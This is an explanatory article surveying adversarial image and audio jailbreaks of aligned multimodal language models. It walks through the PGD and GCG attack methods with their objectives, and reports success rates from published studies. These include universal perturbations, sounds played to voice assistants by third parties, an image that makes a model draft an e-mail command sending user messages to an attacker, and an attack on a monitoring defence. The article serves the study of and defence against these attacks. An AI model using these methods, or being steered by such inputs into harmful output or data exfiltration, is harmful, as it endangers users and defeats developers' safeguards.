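# Image and Audio Inputs as an Attack Surface for Aligned Language Models

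## How images and sound enter a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and many current models also accept images and sound. Developers train these models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call a model with this training *aligned*. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Early jailbreaks were text, such as role-play stories. In 2023 several research groups showed that a specially computed image could have the same effect, and researchers have since disagreed about whether images and sound give an attacker an easier route than text.

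A picture or a recording reaches the model as a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change each number slightly. Text doesn't allow such small changes because it arrives as a sequence of units from a fixed list, so an attacker can only swap one unit for another.

Gemma 4 is the running example here. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. One of these models, E4B, is small enough to run on a laptop and takes text, images and sound as input.

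### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the model uses that number to find a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list) of real numbers. Each embedding in E4B holds 2,560 numbers, according to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), so a ten-token prompt becomes a grid of 10 by 2,560 numbers.

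Forty-two layers then update these vectors and pass information between positions. At the last position, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

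*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout of a chatbot's prompt, in which the developer's instructions come first, followed by the turns of the conversation, with special tokens marking where each turn ends. A customer of a hosted service can usually write only in the user's turn, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can write anywhere, including at the start of the model's reply.

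### What safety training changes

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and the model also learns toxic and dangerous material from that text. Developers then train it on written examples of good replies. Afterwards, people compare alternative replies, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. According to Peláez-González and colleagues, the preferred replies are helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness includes refusing instructions that could hurt someone.

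This process shifts the weights so that, after a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal become very likely and the opening words of compliance very unlikely. It adds no rule that blocks the request, so any input that moves those probabilities far enough can undo the refusal. Many products put separate filters around the model, but Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without them and reported minimal policy violations for both text and image prompts. That test measures the model's behavior on the prompts in the test set. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied the harder question of whether a model stays aligned when an adversary searches for the worst possible input.

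### From a picture to soft tokens

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Gemma 4 first resizes the picture to fit a budget, which limits how many vectors can represent it. Google DeepMind's model card lists budgets of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120. Larger budgets preserve more detail but require more computation. With a budget of 280, the picture may have up to about 645,000 pixels, and both sides must be multiples of 48 pixels. A picture of 960 by 672 pixels fits exactly and needs no resizing, while a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks to 912 by 672.

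The 960 by 672 picture then goes through these steps:

1. The software cuts it into 2,520 square patches, each 16 pixels wide.
2. An encoder, a separate network with 150 million parameters in E4B, turns every patch into a vector of features that also reflects the surrounding patches. The vector has 768 numbers, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a related model with the same encoder design.
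3. A pooling step merges each block of three by three neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 280.
4. A projector, the layer that links encoder and language model, maps each of the 280 vectors from 768 numbers to the 2,560 that the language model expects.

The model places the results, called soft tokens, in the same sequence as the embeddings of the written prompt, and its layers process both in the same way. Each text embedding must be one of the 262,000 rows in the embedding table, but a soft token can lie anywhere in the same 2,560-dimensional space, so it need not match any word.

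Other models differ more in their sizes than in their overall design. Gemma 3 4B, from the previous generation, takes images at a fixed 896 by 896 pixels and turns 4,096 patches into 256 soft tokens, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open models from 2023 used in much of the early attack research, connect an existing image encoder to Vicuna, an existing language model. In that version of LLaVA, the projector is a single linear layer. Gemma 4's 12B model drops the encoder. It converts each block of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers, with one matrix multiplication, a position code and a rescaling step, so the pixels undergo very little computation before reaching the language model.

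### From a sound wave to soft tokens

A recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. For E4B, the software first computes the recording's energy in each of a set of frequency bands, and an audio encoder processes the result in 40-millisecond chunks. The encoder's output vectors have 1,536 numbers each, so here too a projector has to convert them to the language model's width. The encoder-free 12B model projects the measurements directly, in chunks of 640. A recording of the maximum length, 30 seconds, has 480,000 measurements, which that model converts into 750 soft tokens.

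*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "cascaded" systems, which transcribe speech and give the language model ordinary text, from end-to-end systems, which give it a representation of the sound. Most end-to-end systems, including Gemma 4, use continuous soft tokens. Others convert each stretch of sound into discrete audio tokens, which are part of the model's vocabulary alongside words. Some image models do the same with pictures.

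### Gradients, and why words do not have them

If raising the red value of one pixel by 0.001 raises the logarithm of the probability of some reply by 0.00002, the derivative of that log-probability with respect to that value is the ratio, 0.02. A gradient is the list of all such derivatives, one for each number the attacker can change. The example picture has 960 × 672 × 3 values, or about 1.9 million. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all their derivatives in a single backward pass. The gradient shows which way to move every value at once to make the reply more likely.

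Each stage between the pixels and the output probabilities is differentiable, so a small change in the input produces a small, predictable change in the output. The encoder, projector and language model consist of multiplications, additions and smooth or nearly smooth functions, as does the conversion of sound into frequency bands. Carlini and colleagues built their attack on this differentiability, from the image's pixels to the language model's logits.

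Choosing a token is not a differentiable step. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated, and no token lies between them. An attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, but a step in that direction gives a vector that no typed text produces. (An attacker who can feed vectors straight into the model can use that vector anyway, and a sequence of such vectors is called a soft prompt.) In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore used the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. Their method then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist and keeps the best swap.

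Picture files usually store each colour value as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, so pixels are finely graded rather than strictly continuous. The preprocessing code for Gemma 4 in MaxText, an open-source library for running and training language models, divides these integers by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1, which puts neighbouring levels about 0.004 apart. An attacker can treat the values as real numbers during the search and round them at the end. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, which could spoil a perturbation much smaller than one level but matters little to one that spans several. Pixels still differ from text in practice because neighbouring levels have nearly the same effect, so a gradient computed at level 100 is a good guide to level 101. Sound files are commonly even more finely graded, with 65,536 levels.

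### The usual objective and how PGD pursues it

Most gradient-based attacks target only the opening of a harmful reply, because the attacker rarely knows the wording of the full answer in advance. Zou and colleagues chose the phrase "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model extends its own text one token at a time, so a compliant opening makes a compliant continuation likely. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that a model that had begun with harmful text kept producing it without further help. The target includes the restated request because a text prompt could otherwise make "Sure" more likely without producing a harmful answer, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

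For a picture $v$, a text request $x$ and a target phrase $y$, the attacker minimises the loss $L(v) = -\log p(y \mid v, x)$, which falls as the phrase becomes more probable. If the probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the loss drops from about 9.2 to 0.7. The attacker supplies the target phrase and reads off the probability of each of its tokens, so each step needs only one run of the model to compute the loss and does not require generating and judging a reply.

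Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to bring the loss down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it on image classifiers, networks that only assign a label to a picture. Adapted to a jailbreak, one step is

$$v_{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(v_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_v L(v_t))\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The set $S$ holds the pictures the attacker may use, and $\Pi_S$ moves any picture that has left the set back to the nearest one inside it. (In the formula of Mądry and colleagues the step has a plus sign, since an attacker on a classifier wants its loss to rise.)

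The set usually depends on a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) used ε = 16/255 in one of its attacks, which started from a photograph of a panda. A value of 100 in the photograph could then end anywhere from 84 to 116. If each step changes the value by one level and the gradient keeps pushing it upward, it moves to 101, 102 and so on up to 116, and the projection resets any higher value to 116. The paper also reports attacks with no budget, which started from random noise and allowed any legal pixel value.

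PGD can in principle stop at a poor solution, because following the gradient doesn't guarantee finding the best one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The solutions were far apart but had almost the same loss, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

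A low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak, because a model can open with the target phrase and then give a harmless or useless answer. Studies therefore also judge the replies. Carlini and colleagues checked whether the output contained a chosen toxic word. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used another language model to rate how harmful and how helpful each reply was. Attack success rates from studies with different criteria are not directly comparable.

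### What the attacker has and whom the attack is aimed at

PGD uses gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights. Having the weights is called white-box access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 has it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as is usually the case for customers of a commercial service. A black-box attacker can try many inputs and keep what works, or can compute an attack on a model whose weights are public and hope that it also works on the target.

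Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish *universality* from *transfer*. An image is universal if it makes one model comply with many different harmful requests, and it transfers if it works on models that were not used to make it. An attack can have either property without the other. The attacker sums the loss over many requests to make an image universal, and over several models to try to make it transfer.

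The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants forbidden output for themselves, from a malicious third party, who plants data for an honest user's assistant to read. A malicious user doesn't need to hide the attack and can submit a picture that looks like coloured static, so the perturbation budget matters little. A third party who puts a picture on a web page or in an e-mail may need it to look normal, and usually cannot know what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues studied an audio version, in which the attacker plays a sound just after someone else finishes speaking to a voice assistant. The same sound has to work after many different prompts and despite the room's echo.

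### Three positions

Qi and colleagues argue that visual input is vulnerable to attack because it is continuous and high-dimensional, while attacks through text require a harder search over discrete tokens. By their reasoning, adding vision or hearing to an aligned model makes it easier to break.

Carlini and colleagues interpret similar evidence differently. Their text attacks mostly failed on aligned models, while their image attacks succeeded. They took the image results as proof that some input vectors can produce harmful behaviour, and conjectured that better text attacks could produce it too. If they are right, the weakness lies in the language model, and images are a convenient way to expose it.

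A third position is that only attackers who have a model's weights pose a danger. It rests largely on a study by Schaeffer and colleagues of more than 40 vision-language models (language models that also accept images). Their adversarial images worked against the models they were optimised on but had little or no effect on others, unless the models were very similar. They did not claim that transfer is impossible. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest that text transfers because it is data that all models share, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to one model's internal representations, which other models do not share. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that are both universal and transferable, so the finding that images rarely transfer is itself open to challenge.

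## The case that images and sound are the weakest input

Qi and colleagues made this case in June 2023, within months of the release of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives an attacker 150,528 values to adjust using gradients. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to protect image classifiers from this kind of attack without solving the problem. A developer who connects an image encoder to a language model gives the language model the same weakness.

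Qi and colleagues also argue that fooling a language model has worse consequences than fooling a classifier, which only produces a wrong label. A language model can write disinformation, threats or advice on committing a crime, and in some products it controls a robot or operates other software. Cameras and microphones also give attackers physical routes into the system. They conclude that each new kind of input needs its own defences, because safety training on text does not automatically protect the others.

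### One image and many harmful requests

To test the argument, Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences: 21 about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity as a whole. They obtained them by prompting LLaMA-1, an early language model without safety training. They then searched for an image $v$ that made the sentences $y_1, \dots, y_{66}$ as probable as possible, by minimising

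$$L(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log p(y_i \mid v)$$

The formula contains no request and no phrase such as "Sure, here is". The search ran for 5,000 steps of PGD, each using eight of the sentences and moving colour values by one level out of 255. In some runs the image had to stay within 16, 32 or 64 levels of the panda photograph, while other runs had no such limit.

The idea came from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input without changing its weights. Qi and colleagues reasoned that an image could similarly adapt a model to a harmful style of answering, and that the effect might extend beyond the sentences in the sample.

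Their main target was the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each instruction and read the replies themselves, counting a reply as a success if it contained the requested harmful content. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Input added to the instruction | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
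|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimised image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimised image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimised image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The columns for disinformation and for violence and crime matter most, because the 66 sentences covered neither subject. A single image still raised the success rate for disinformation from 49% to 91%. Qi and colleagues also ran 1,000 more prompts from an existing collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 9% of the replies when the prompts came with an ordinary image and 21% to 25% when they came with an optimised one. A few of the flagged replies concerned self-harm, which the 66 sentences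 did not cover either.

In the ordinary-image row, MiniGPT-4 complied with half of the requests about violence and crime before any attack, so this evidence only shows images overcoming weak refusals. The last column is also less reliable than the others. Every figure in it is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that it covers only three instructions with ten replies each.

LLaVA was a better test of safety training because the version used was built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Qi and colleagues considered the most thoroughly aligned open language model of the time. They tested it on a benchmark of 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier judged the output. LLaVA's continuations were toxic 9% of the time with an ordinary image and 52% of the time with the best optimised image. On the same benchmark, the rate rose from 35% to 67% for MiniGPT-4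 and from 34% to 61% for a third model, InstructBLIP. LLaVA's stronger training made its initial rate much lower, but the attack raised that rate by more percentage points than it did for either of the other models. However, the benchmark measures toxic language, and a model that continues a passage with insults may still refuse to help with a crime.

Qi and colleagues also tried a defence called DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then has an image generator redraw it without the noise. At the middle of three noise levels, the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs that were toxic fell to between 33% and 38%, close to the share with an ordinary image. They warned that an attacker who knew of the defence might find a way around it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the defence out.

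### The same attack through text

The last row of the table comes from a comparison that Qi and colleagues designed to isolate the effect of the input type. MiniGPT-4 turns a picture into 32 soft tokens, so they replaced these with the embeddings of 32 ordinary text tokens. They kept the same 66 sentences, loss and 5,000 steps, and did not limit how strange the text could look. A discrete search chose the tokens by considering 50 possible substitutions at a time, and took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack.

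Despite the extra computation, the text search ended with a higher loss than even the image search with the tightest budget. It weakened the model's safety training in three of the four categories, but in the fourth, violence and crime, the success rate fell from 50% to 24%. The gap between text and images was smaller on the toxicity benchmark, where the text produced toxic output 55% of the time and the image with ε = 16/255 did so 54% of the time.

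The comparison supports the claim that images were easier to optimise than text with the methods of mid-2023, but not a more general claim, because it used only one discrete algorithm and held the text to 32 tokens, a limit that a real attacker would not face. Qi and colleagues wrote that no theory guarantees an advantage for images, and that better discrete methods might narrow the gap. Zou and colleagues published their text attack shortly afterwards.

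### Counting possible images

In a footnote, Qi and colleagues express the difference between the two inputs as a count. Each of the 150,528 values in a picture can take 256 levels, so the number of possible pictures is

$$256^{3 \times 224 \times 224} = 256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

The picture occupies 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input. If an attacker fills those positions with words from a dictionary of 10,000, the number of possible texts is

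$$(10^4)^{32} = 10^{128}$$

These figures show how much more freedom an image gives per position, but they don't show that an image attack is easier, because they don't measure what share of the candidates would work as jailbreaks. No one could try all $10^{128}$ texts or every possible image, so both attacks need a method for finding good candidates. The advantage of pixels is that the gradient provides one.

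The count also treats two pictures as different if a single value differs by one level. The encoder compresses the whole picture into 32 vectors, and a great many pictures produce nearly the same vectors. The text figure depends on the length chosen. A text of about 90,600 words, roughly the length of a novel, has as many possible versions as the picture.

The results in the table support the same conclusion. With ε = 32/255, each colour value has at most 65 permitted levels, which allows no more than about $10^{272{,}900}$ pictures. Removing the limit multiplies that number by at least $10^{89{,}600}$, but the success rate for violence and crime went from 87% to 84%, a difference small enough to be chance.

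### Success on every model within 500 steps

Carlini and colleagues reported a more lopsided result in the same month. They attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Each attack started from random coloured noise and used PGD to make the model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The user's messages were harmless and came from a public collection of chats. They set no effective perturbation budget and allowed at most 500 steps, a tenth as many as Qi and colleagues used. The attack succeeded every time on all four models.

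They also measured how far each image had moved from its starting point, as the straight-line distance between the original and altered colour values. The mean distance was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 pixels square, a distance of 3.91 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.01, or two to three of the 255 levels. LLaVA's images moved about a quarter as far.

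Carlini and colleagues reported the distance to show how easy the attack was. They concluded that details of a model's design matter greatly. They described LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the distances they reported differ by a factor of only three to five.

The 100% figure depends on an easy test, which counted an attack as successful if the chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the reply. In their text experiments, Carlini and colleagues noticed that this test could count a reply in which the model swore and then said it was joking. The image experiment therefore shows that an attacker could control the first words of a reply almost at will. A few examples outside the main test went further. One attacked model gave advice on getting away with a murder, which it had refused to give without the adversarial image, though Carlini and colleagues called the advice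 poor.

### Image attacks since 2023

Later attacks are stronger, but much of the work still uses models from 2023. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes images that divert a model's attention from its safety instructions. On the open model Qwen-VL, they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 61% for an earlier method. The effect mostly survived slight random noise and small shifts in brightness and colour, but JPEG compression and blurring reduced success to a low level. Many websites and apps routinely compress pictures, so an attacker would have to account for this when searching for an image that works.

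Other attacks optimise both the image and the text. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) alters both and trains a separate model to write text for the end of the prompt. The success rate of a combined attack can't measure how much the image contributes on its own.

A smooth input can help even an attacker who has no gradients. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Methods of this type shift all the pixels slightly in a random pattern, shift them the opposite way, and compare the two results. Repeating this with many patterns approximates the direction for the next step. The method reached 83% on InstructBLIP, one of the models that Qi and colleagues had attacked. It works only because a small shift in the pixels has a small, measurable effect, which supports the argument from continuity.

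An attack on a defended model provides evidence against the position. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) adds a defence to LLaVA-1.5-7B that monitors the vectors inside the model. When these move far enough in a direction typical of jailbreaks, the defence removes that part of the movement. The attacker knew the weights, the monitored directions and the threshold. They could replace the top quarter of the picture with anything, and ran 3,000 steps of PGD with a penalty for triggering the defence.

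The best patch worked on 14 of 100 harmful requests, while a patch made without knowledge of the defence worked on 12. Access to gradients did not guarantee success. But one patch had to work for all 100 requests, which is harder than making a separate patch for each. Defences against adversarial images have also often looked strong until someone designed a better attack.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tests the newest models in this group. Its attacks change what a model reports seeing, for example from a military tank to an ambulance, while the picture looks the same to a person. When the goal was to make the model describe a randomly chosen second image instead, the attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on IBM's Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation budgets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small perturbations but became increasingly vulnerable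 as they grew. The encoders of these newer models can therefore still be manipulated, but the paper does not study jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the same images could overcome a refusal.

### Plain speech and optimised sound

The evidence for sound is more recent and includes larger models. Speech alone, without any optimisation, weakened refusals only slightly in a test by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025). *JALMBench* put 246 harmful requests to 12 audio-language models (language models that also accept sound). On average, the models complied with 21.5% of the requests when spoken and 17.0% when written.

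Jailbreaks written for text can even become less effective when spoken. Chen and colleagues converted five kinds of text jailbreak into speech. The jailbreaks succeeded 42.7% of the time as text but only 9.1% of the time as speech on end-to-end models. One of the five relied on punctuation and other special tokens, which a synthetic voice cannot pronounce. Others were too long for the audio encoder, which may accept no more than 30 seconds.

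Optimised sound had a much larger effect. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) used PGD to add noise to 246 spoken requests for two models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The success rate was 0% when the underlying language models received the requests as text, and also when the audio models received them as clean speech or as speech with random noise. With optimised noise, it rose to 79% on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni.

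Random noise had no effect, so the attack depended on the particular pattern that gradient optimisation produced. However, the 0% for text comes from plain requests. Djanibekov and colleagues optimised the audio but not the text, so their experiment can't show which input is weaker against an attacker who makes an equal effort on both.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, tested Qwen3-Omni, a newer and larger model with 30 billion parameters. They used 50 harmful requests, each in two synthetic voices, and optimised a separate perturbation for every recording. They changed the usual objective by basing the target phrase on how the model under attack opens its answers to harmless questions. They also added a loss term that penalises replies that end right after that phrase, because a safety-trained model might otherwise stop there.

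They counted a reply as a success on a simple test if it did not begin with a standard refusal, and on a stricter test if another language model judged that it complied with the request. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Model | Plain speech, judged compliant | Optimised, no refusal at the start | Optimised, judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1 | 100 | 65 |
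| LLaMA-Omni | 49 | 100 | 71 |

The search took an average of 257 steps on Qwen3-Omni. That model provides the best evidence here that the weakness persists in models newer than those of 2023, because it refused every plain spoken request and then complied with most of the altered ones. LLaMA-Omni is a less useful target because it complied with half of the requests before they were altered. Djanibekov and colleagues had reported 0% compliance for clean speech on a model of the same name. The difference may arise because they counted only replies that matched the target response, which would miss compliance worded differently.

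The second and third columns differ enough to change how older results should be read. An earlier attack that Fang and colleagues ran for comparison removed the opening refusal on Qwen3-Omni every time, yet the judge found compliance in only 42% of the replies. Their own search normally stopped once the model gave the words of the target phrase an average probability of about 0.9. Stopping at 0.7 took only 75 steps but reduced the rate of compliance from 87% to 32%.

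The same experiments bear on the argument from dimension. Fang and colleagues divided each recording into short stretches, about 60 on average, and found that 16% of them accounted for 90% of the gradient's energy. When they changed only the quarter of the stretches with the strongest gradient at each step, success on Qwen3-Omni stayed at 86%, though the search needed about 25% more steps. When they changed only 5%, success fell to 38%. A recording evidently has far more adjustable values than this attack needs at any one step, so the number of values explains only part of the attack's success.

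### One sound for many requests

A universal perturbation is more useful to an attacker than one made for a single recording. Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, turned 520 harmful requests into speech, used 80% of them to compute one perturbation for each of four models, and tested it on the rest. Each perturbation changed the energy in selected frequency bands. A separate safety model classified the replies as harmful or not. The average success rate rose from 18% for plain speech to 88%, with a range of 82% to 92%.

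Most of these tests used 48 of the 128 frequency bands. Wang and colleagues chose bands that strongly affected the harmful target phrase but had little effect on a speech recogniser's accuracy. On Qwen2-Audio this gave 92%, compared with 83% for 48 bands chosen at random. Letting the attacker alter more of the input again did not improve the attack. Using all 128 bands gave 79%, because the perturbation then garbled the request itself.

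In one of their failures, the request was for a script (a small computer program) that collects and sells people's data. The altered recording made the model open with the target phrase, "Sure! Here is a step-by-step guide", but the model then explained how to write a script for a short film. The attack had met its mathematical objective without producing anything harmful. Smoothing the sound as a defense also cut the attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 92% to 57%. Wang and colleagues did not test their perturbations by playing them in a real room.

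Chen and colleagues did address playback through a loudspeaker. While searching for an effective sound, they applied the echoes of many rooms to it so that it would not depend on one room. For a malicious user who controls the whole recording, a universal perturbation succeeded at least 87% of the time when supplied as a file, and their attack reached 88% when played through a loudspeaker. For a third party who can only play a sound after someone else has spoken, the figures were 76% and 70%. The sound could pass for music, birdsong or ordinary speech, and in a separate test half a second of it was enough for the attack to work.

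The two sets of figures measure different things. When the attacker was the user, a classifier checked whether the reply was harmful. When the attacker was a third party, Chen and colleagues mostly checked whether the assistant gave one fixed, rude refusal instead of an answer. That refusal deprives the user of a service and shows that a third party can control the assistant's reply, but causing it is very different from obtaining dangerous help.

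Attacks that change the words can do as well as attacks that change the waveform. Wang and colleagues' audio perturbation averaged 88% success, while a method that splits the harmful request between speech and written text, without any optimisation, averaged 90%. The most successful attack in the tests of Peng and colleagues reached 96% by having another language model rewrite the spoken request over up to 30 rounds. A version of the same attack that uses gradients did less well. All of these attacks enter through the audio input, so they support the claim that it is poorly defended. But rewording a request makes no use of the fact that sound is continuous, so the success of rewording does not support the explanation that Qi and colleagues gave for images.

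## The case that the weakness lies in the language model itself

If the weakness lies in the language model, an image is only one way to deliver vectors that the model handles badly, and a model that reads only text has the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues reached this view in the text half of their 2023 study, where they asked why text attacks on aligned models kept failing.

### Searches that missed known solutions

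Carlini and colleagues attacked three models through text: GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training; a LLaMA model with chat training but no training to refuse; and Vicuna, which has both. The attacker had to make the model open its reply with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens during a harmless conversation. The attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's turn, before or after the user's own question, but could not change the marker that opens the model's turn.

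The experiments used two existing search methods. ARCA replaces one token at a time. GBDA uses gradients to adjust a probability distribution over tokens and then draws real tokens from it. The table shows each method's success rate as a percentage.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after it | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
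| LLaMA, chat training only | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Safety training may explain only part of the Vicuna row. When the added tokens came before the question, ARCA did no better on the LLaMA model than on Vicuna. LLaMA was never trained to refuse, so its resistance must have another cause. With the tokens in the other position, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, so Vicuna's training probably made that attack harder.

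To find out whether the searches were too weak, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They took Wikipedia passages that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always writes "Obama". They put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of each passage, or a million random ones where there were too many to try. Very rarely, a sequence changed the continuation. If the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", for example, GPT-2 is likely to write a closing bracket instead. They kept problems where the unusual continuation appeared about once in a million tries, and tested whether each search method could find any sequence that produced it.

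ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution had needed, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Because both methods missed most of the solutions known to exist, the low success rates on Vicuna were not evidence of safety.

Brute force takes a lot of computation, so the tests used only GPT-2. Their target words were also harmless, so the results were not evidence of danger. Carlini and colleagues inferred from their image attacks that Vicuna probably had an undiscovered text prompt that would elicit harmful output, but they presented this only as a conjecture. The inference has a gap because the possible texts of a given length are a finite set of points in the space of input vectors, and the vectors that elicit harmful output might all lie elsewhere.

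### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The conjecture gained support a month later, in July 2023, from Zou and colleagues, a team that included two of the people who had made it. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix one token at a time.

Suppose that position $i$ of the suffix holds token $a$, with embedding $E_a$, and that $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with token $b$ is

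$$\Delta L \approx g_i^\top (E_b - E_a)$$

One backward pass gives $g_i$ for all 20 positions, and multiplying by the embedding table gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between two embeddings, which may be far apart, so it is often wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each position, or 5,120 in all. Each step tests 512 of these, drawn at random, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. The full search runs for 500 steps, which requires 256,000 runs of the model. The image attacks of Carlini and colleagues needed at most 500 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

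Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods. GBDA and PEZ work with continuous vectors that they convert to tokens. AutoPrompt is nearly the same as GCG but chooses one position before it tests replacements. The first two columns of results show the percentage of searches that made the model produce one exact harmful string. The last two show the percentage of 100 new requests on which a single suffix, made from 25 other requests, succeeded.

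| Method | Vicuna, exact string | Llama-2-Chat, exact string | Vicuna, new requests | Llama-2-Chat, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 98 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 98 | 84 |

These results support the conjecture for both models, including Llama-2-Chat, which had the stronger safety training. They also suggest that a better search only partly explains GCG's success. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, matched GCG on new requests to Vicuna when given the same objective, which was to make the model begin with a compliant opening that restates the request. The choice of objective seems to have mattered more than the search method on Vicuna, although the search mattered a great deal on Llama-2-Chat.

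### Text and images on the same model

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran GCG and image attacks against one model, a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Each attack had three separate goals. The first was an ordinary jailbreak. The second was to make the model answer any question with one fixed sentence directing the user to a website. The third was to make it copy the user's message into a correctly formatted command that e-mails the message to the attacker. The table gives the percentage success rates on inputs that the search had not used.

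| Attack | Jailbreak | Fixed sentence | E-mail command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG text, 32 tokens | 82 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Image, ε = 8/255 | 92 | 99 | 73 |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
| Image, no limit | 64 | 100 | 100 |

On jailbreaks, the gap between image and text attacks is ten requests out of 100, and the image without a limit did worse than the text. Bailey and colleagues thought this image had overfitted, so that the model gave the target phrase but then failed to answer the request. On the other two goals, text attacks did far worse than images. Most text attacks aimed at the fixed sentence did produce it, but the model added extra words, and only an exact match counted.

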